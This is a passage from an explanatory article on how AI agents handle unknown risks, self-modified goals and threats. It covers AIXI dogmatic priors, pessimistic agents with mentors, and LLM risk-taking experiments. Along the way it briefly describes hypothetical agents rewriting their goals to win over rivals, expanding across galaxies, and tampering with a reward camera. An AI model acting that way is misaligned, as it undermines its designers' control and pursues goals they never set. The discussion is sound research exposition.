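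A series of changes can also defeat the original goal. In another of their examples, a paper-clip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and to trust each other, both rewrite their goals to value clips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a third machine, which values thumbtacks but wants to destroy paper clips, and which threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their current goals, the extra thumbtacks they could all make together outweigh the loss of every clip, so they agree. The paper-clip maker now wants to destroy paper clips, though it chose each change willingly. It could have prevented this by making the first change only if any later change also had to be an improvement by its original goal, but that condition might make its allies trust it less.

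A machine that has changed its goal also has to consider unknown threats from its former self. Miller and colleagues begin their paper with a story about a paper-clip maker that has come to value human welfare. It worries that its former self may have hidden a program that will restore the old goal. It remembers not having been clever enough to do this, but its former self could have planted false memories. It devotes a lot of computing power to searching for the program and briefly considers destroying itself, but decides that the danger is too improbable to justify that. It then expands across nearby galaxies, which it couldn't have done if it had put all its resources into the search.

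### Competition for survival

Miller and colleagues describe a situation in which agents give up nearly everything for survival. Many machines with the same technology compete for limited resources that they need to survive. Any machine slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies, and the machines don't coordinate to reduce the competition. Each can gain a small advantage by rewriting its utility function to put less weight on its original goal and more on things that make others treat it well, such as keeping promises to allies. A machine that refuses loses to one that does this. The survivors end up with utility functions devoted almost entirely to influencing other machines.

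They compare this to perfect competition in economics, where firms compete away all their profits. The machines would do better if they all agreed to preserve a minimum share of their original goals, but each would have an incentive to cheat. In the first model, the factory machine could stop at 80% because the hazard depended only on its own spending. If the hazard depended on how its spending compared with its rivals', each increase by one machine could force the others to follow.

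The 2026 post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a similar argument. It grants that reasoning alone can't give a goal to a mind that starts with no assumptions, but predicts that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open will have an advantage. This prediction is about which agents will survive, so it gives a paper-clip maker no reason to abandon paper clips. It also depends on there being rivals. Miller and colleagues think a machine far more powerful than everything else wouldn't need to change its goal for the sake of other agents, so it could go on making paper clips.

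## How do designed learning agents and current language models handle these cases?

Claims about what an intelligent machine would do are easier to check when the machine is specified exactly. The best-known agent specified this way is Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. It starts with a version of the Solomonoff prior over all the computable environments it might be in. At each step, it takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and updates its credences by Bayes' rule. It follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could do this, but AIXI's mistakes can't be due to a lack of computing power.

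AIXI's utility is bounded, so a mugger can't get it to comply just by naming ever larger numbers. But with an unlucky prior, AIXI may act as if it were complying with a threat even when nobody has made one.

### A fear that evidence never corrects

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" that has this effect. They start with any rule that a computer could follow, such as "never open the east storeroom", and add a hypothesis to AIXI's list. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves as AIXI otherwise expects while AIXI follows the rule, but if AIXI ever breaks the rule, every later reward is zero, the lowest on a scale from 0 to 1.

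Suppose AIXI gives this hypothesis a credence of 99%. On a scale where 1 means full reward at every step, opening the storeroom can't be worth more than 0.01, because there is a 99% chance that it yields no reward. AIXI therefore keeps the door shut as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by obeying. Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable prior can make this threshold as close to zero as one likes.

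AIXI also never finds out that it is wrong. While the door stays shut, the added hypothesis predicts exactly the same observations as AIXI's other beliefs, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the credence would still be 99% after a thousand years. Yudkowsky's Pascal's Muggle can't be persuaded by the strong evidence it sees, whereas AIXI never opens the door to get the evidence that would immediately correct it.

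AIXI assigns the threat a very high probability in this example, and a tiny probability would rarely have the same effect. Suppose obeying the rule is worth 0.5, and opening the storeroom would be worth 0.6 if it were safe. AIXI then keeps the door shut only if its credence in permanent zero reward is above one in six. A credence of one in a billion would keep the door shut only if opening it offered an improvement of less than about one part in a billion.

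Even a sensible designer might choose a dogmatic prior, because a Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of programming language, and nobody has found a uniquely natural one. The choice matters little for an agent that only makes predictions, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection. They even describe a language, which they admit is unnatural, that makes all actions equally good for an AIXI with a finite lifetime. Every program in this language begins with random bits that scramble what the actions do.

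Leike later adapted the dogmatic prior to a wider range of agents in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credence in each, and acts as though it were true. An agent with 1% credence that the storeroom is safe would eventually open it.

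But if the storeroom really is deadly, the agent learns this too late. An agent that tries everything will eventually try whatever destroys it.

### Planning for the worst likely case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that leaves risky exploration to a mentor. The mentor could be a person or a policy that the designers already trust. A number β (beta) between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent does the following:

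1. It updates its credence in each of its world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how the world responds to actions.
2. It ranks the models by credence and keeps the most probable ones until their total credence exceeds β.
3. It works out the lowest expected reward that each policy has under any of these models, and picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It decides whether to follow that policy or let the mentor choose the next action.

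Suppose the factory machine works this way and is choosing whether to use a new solvent to clean its press. The table gives the value of each choice on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Credence | Value of the new solvent | Value of the old solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new solvent is harmless | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| It slowly wears out the pipes | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| It destroys the press at once | 0.04 | 0 | 0.70 |
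| All other models | 0.03 | not calculated | not calculated |

An agent that maximised expected reward would use the new solvent, which is worth at least 0.81 on average. With β at 0.90, the pessimistic agent keeps the top two models and also uses the new solvent, since the solvent's worst value under those models is 0.75. With β at 0.95, the agent must also keep the third model. The new solvent's worst value is then 0, so the agent stays with the old one.

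To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, in proportion to its credences. It lets the mentor decide if the mentor's result in that world would exceed the agent's own worst-case result by more than a random margin. Suppose the agent knows the mentor would use the new solvent, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With β at 0.95, the agent asks 8% to 9% of the time. If the mentor then uses the solvent and the press survives, the third model is refuted and the agent can use the solvent itself, whereas an AIXI with a dogmatic prior has no mentor to open the storeroom for it.

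The agent also asks its mentor what to do whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero. This is a sensible response to some rival threats. For example, the agent asks if one of its models predicts permanent zero reward for paying a mugger and another predicts the same for refusing. It will usually not keep a model of a threat if its credence in that model is one in a billion. But if its credence is spread thinly over a huge number of models, it may have to keep very improbable ones, and it then plans for them as seriously as for the rest.

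### What the pessimist's caution buys and costs

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers did not describe the event in advance. For any such event, there is a possible world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, this model fits the evidence as well as the true model does, so the agent's credence in it stays at a fixed fraction of its credence in the true model. If the pessimism parameter β is high enough, the agent keeps taking this model into account and avoids the event. The dogmatic prior uses the same construction, but here it serves as a safety device.

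The chance that the agent causes the event, without the mentor having caused it first, is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the agent's prior credence in the true world-model and *c* is the fixed fraction. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, the designers must set β at 0.9999999 to keep this chance below 1%. For a danger that nobody can describe, they can't calculate *c*, so they can't tell whether their β is high enough. The proof also assumes that the agent has the true world-model among its hypotheses, and that recognising the event doesn't take too much computing.

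The guarantee covers only events that the agent's own actions cause, so it doesn't cover a comet hitting the factory. It applies to good events as well as bad ones, so at a given β, the agent may refuse to try an excellent new manufacturing process just because nobody has tried it.

Even so, pessimism doesn't have to stop the agent from doing its job. Cohen and Hutter prove that its policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the chance it asks for help falls towards zero. If the factory machine's reward depends on making crates and its mentor makes plenty of them, the machine can't spend everything on defence forever. In one toy example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the larger reward more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

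These results apply in the long run and don't limit how long the agent may take to catch up. The agent also needs far too much computing power to be practical unless its set of world-models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter hope that engineers can approximate it, but they cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which a more extreme kind of pessimism did more harm than good.

Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward, as in the earlier example of a camera that reads a number from a box, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. A pessimistic agent would use the less favourable model to decide whether to cover the camera. In that model, the reward depends on the number on the box, so the agent would gain little by covering the camera.

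### Missing probability as death or ignorance

AIXI also has trouble with the unknown because some of its hypotheses are programs that stop making predictions. One such program might assign a 45% chance that the press runs tomorrow and a 45% chance that it doesn't, leaving the remaining 10% unassigned. No general method can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI can't exclude them.

Wyeth and Hutter compare two ways to treat the missing probability. One treats it as the chance that the agent dies, so its history ends there. The other treats it as ignorance, so the agent considers every way of distributing the missing 10% and uses the one with the lowest expected utility. If rewards can be zero but never negative, both methods give the same answer, because the worst that can follow is zero reward forever.

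They can disagree when zero reward is impossible. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can choose a reward of 1 or 2 at each step, but choosing 2 carries a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards start at 1/2 and halve at each step. If the missing probability means death, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the agent knows that rewards are never below 1, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should choose 2.

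Interpreting missing probability as a chance of death has stranger consequences when rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work in which an agent whose rewards were all negative became suicidal, because death stopped the losses. They know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death. But they say that treating it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, because the agent could instead scale up its predictions until they add up to 1.

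### What language models offer for the St. Petersburg game

Current language models don't come with a stated prior or utility function, so researchers have to infer from their answers how they handle risk. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay, as a single number in dollars, to play the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each toss and the expected winnings are infinite. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and the newest dated from April 2026. Each model answered 10 times at temperature 0, a setting that makes its answers vary as little as possible, and 30 times at 0.7, which allows more variation. The researchers then took each model's median answer.

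At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 models gave a finite price, with a median of $20. At temperature 0.7, 26 did, with a median of $10. People also offer small sums for this game, so the models look sensibly cautious. When a different prompt made them calculate the expected winnings first, 23 models still gave a finite price at both temperatures.

Huang and colleagues then changed the game to see whether the models' answers would change as people's do.

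| Change | What they count as a human-like answer | What they count as following the mathematics | Models following the mathematics (temperature 0 / 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game stops after 20 tosses | Less than for the full game | $21 | 25 / 26 |
| The player has $10,000 and plays 100 times | More than for one game, but under $100 | $100 a game | 15 / 13 |
| The player has $10,000 instead of $100 | Somewhat more, but not everything | All or nearly all the money | 13 / 13 |
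| The player has a low-, middle- or high-paid job | More for better-paid jobs | An infinite or extreme price | 0 / 0 |

The last column can also include infinite or unaffordable prices for the other changes. For the jobs, most models gave finite prices that didn't rise steadily with pay.

Stopping the game after 20 tosses makes the expected winnings exactly $21, and most models offered that amount. So they gave full weight to the top prize of about a million dollars, although its chance is only about 1 in 524,000. But the shortened game never pays more than the full one, and it pays less if the first 20 tosses are all tails. A model that offers $10 for the full game and $21 for the shortened one offers more for the worse game, which means it can't be treating small chances consistently.

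The models that offered $100 a game for 100 games were prepared to spend all $10,000 with only a little over a 1% chance of winning it back.

The models may have given low prices in the original game because they had learned that reasonable answers to such questions are small numbers. This would produce human-like answers without human-like reasoning. At temperature 0, adding the words "Imagine you are a human" raised the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 patterns stayed in the same category. Huang and colleagues didn't ask a new group of people the same questions, and their results don't show what inside the models causes these patterns. The models also had no money of their own to lose, so their stated prices may not predict what they would do with a real budget.

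### Wording and overconfidence

How someone describes a danger can affect a model's choice even when the odds don't change. Payne (2025) tested this in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* using prospect theory, according to which people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. He collected 2,550 decisions from GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

In one scenario, a coach chooses between a certain gain of half a point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two. All three have the same expected value. When the game was tied, the models chose the riskiest option 0.8% of the time. When the team was behind and the same options prevented further losses, they chose it 85.6% of the time. The effect reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where the models made safe choices 87.2% of the time when the description stressed losses and 41.6% of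 the time when it stressed gains. The framing effect disappeared when Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the options in purely mathematical form.

A designer therefore can't assume that a model will treat "your factory may be destroyed" and "your factory may survive" as the same problem. But the smallest probability in the coaching example is 25%, so the result may not apply to one-in-a-billion dangers.

Even a model that makes consistent choices can base them on bad probability estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 among the newest. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid a simulated $1 for success and cost a simulated $1 for failure. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided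 whether to accept. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them.

Every model was overconfident, but given their own estimates, the models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, usually with some risk aversion. After learning from its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly zero profit. In a separate test on longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models with extra reasoning did no better than those without it.

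This is better evidence about decision-making than a single stated price, because it compares each choice with the model's own credence. But the contracts involved moderate probabilities and a loss of one dollar, so they don't show whether a model can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, or whether either would determine what it does.

None of these three experiments tested a model on Pascal's mugging. A researcher could do so by giving a model a budget and a task, then having a stranger make the same unsupported threat against a thousand lives, a trillion and 10³⁰. If the model gave up more of its budget as the number rose, it would be vulnerable. If it refused every time, the researcher would still need to try unfamiliar versions, since the model may have learned the right answer from published discussions of the original story.
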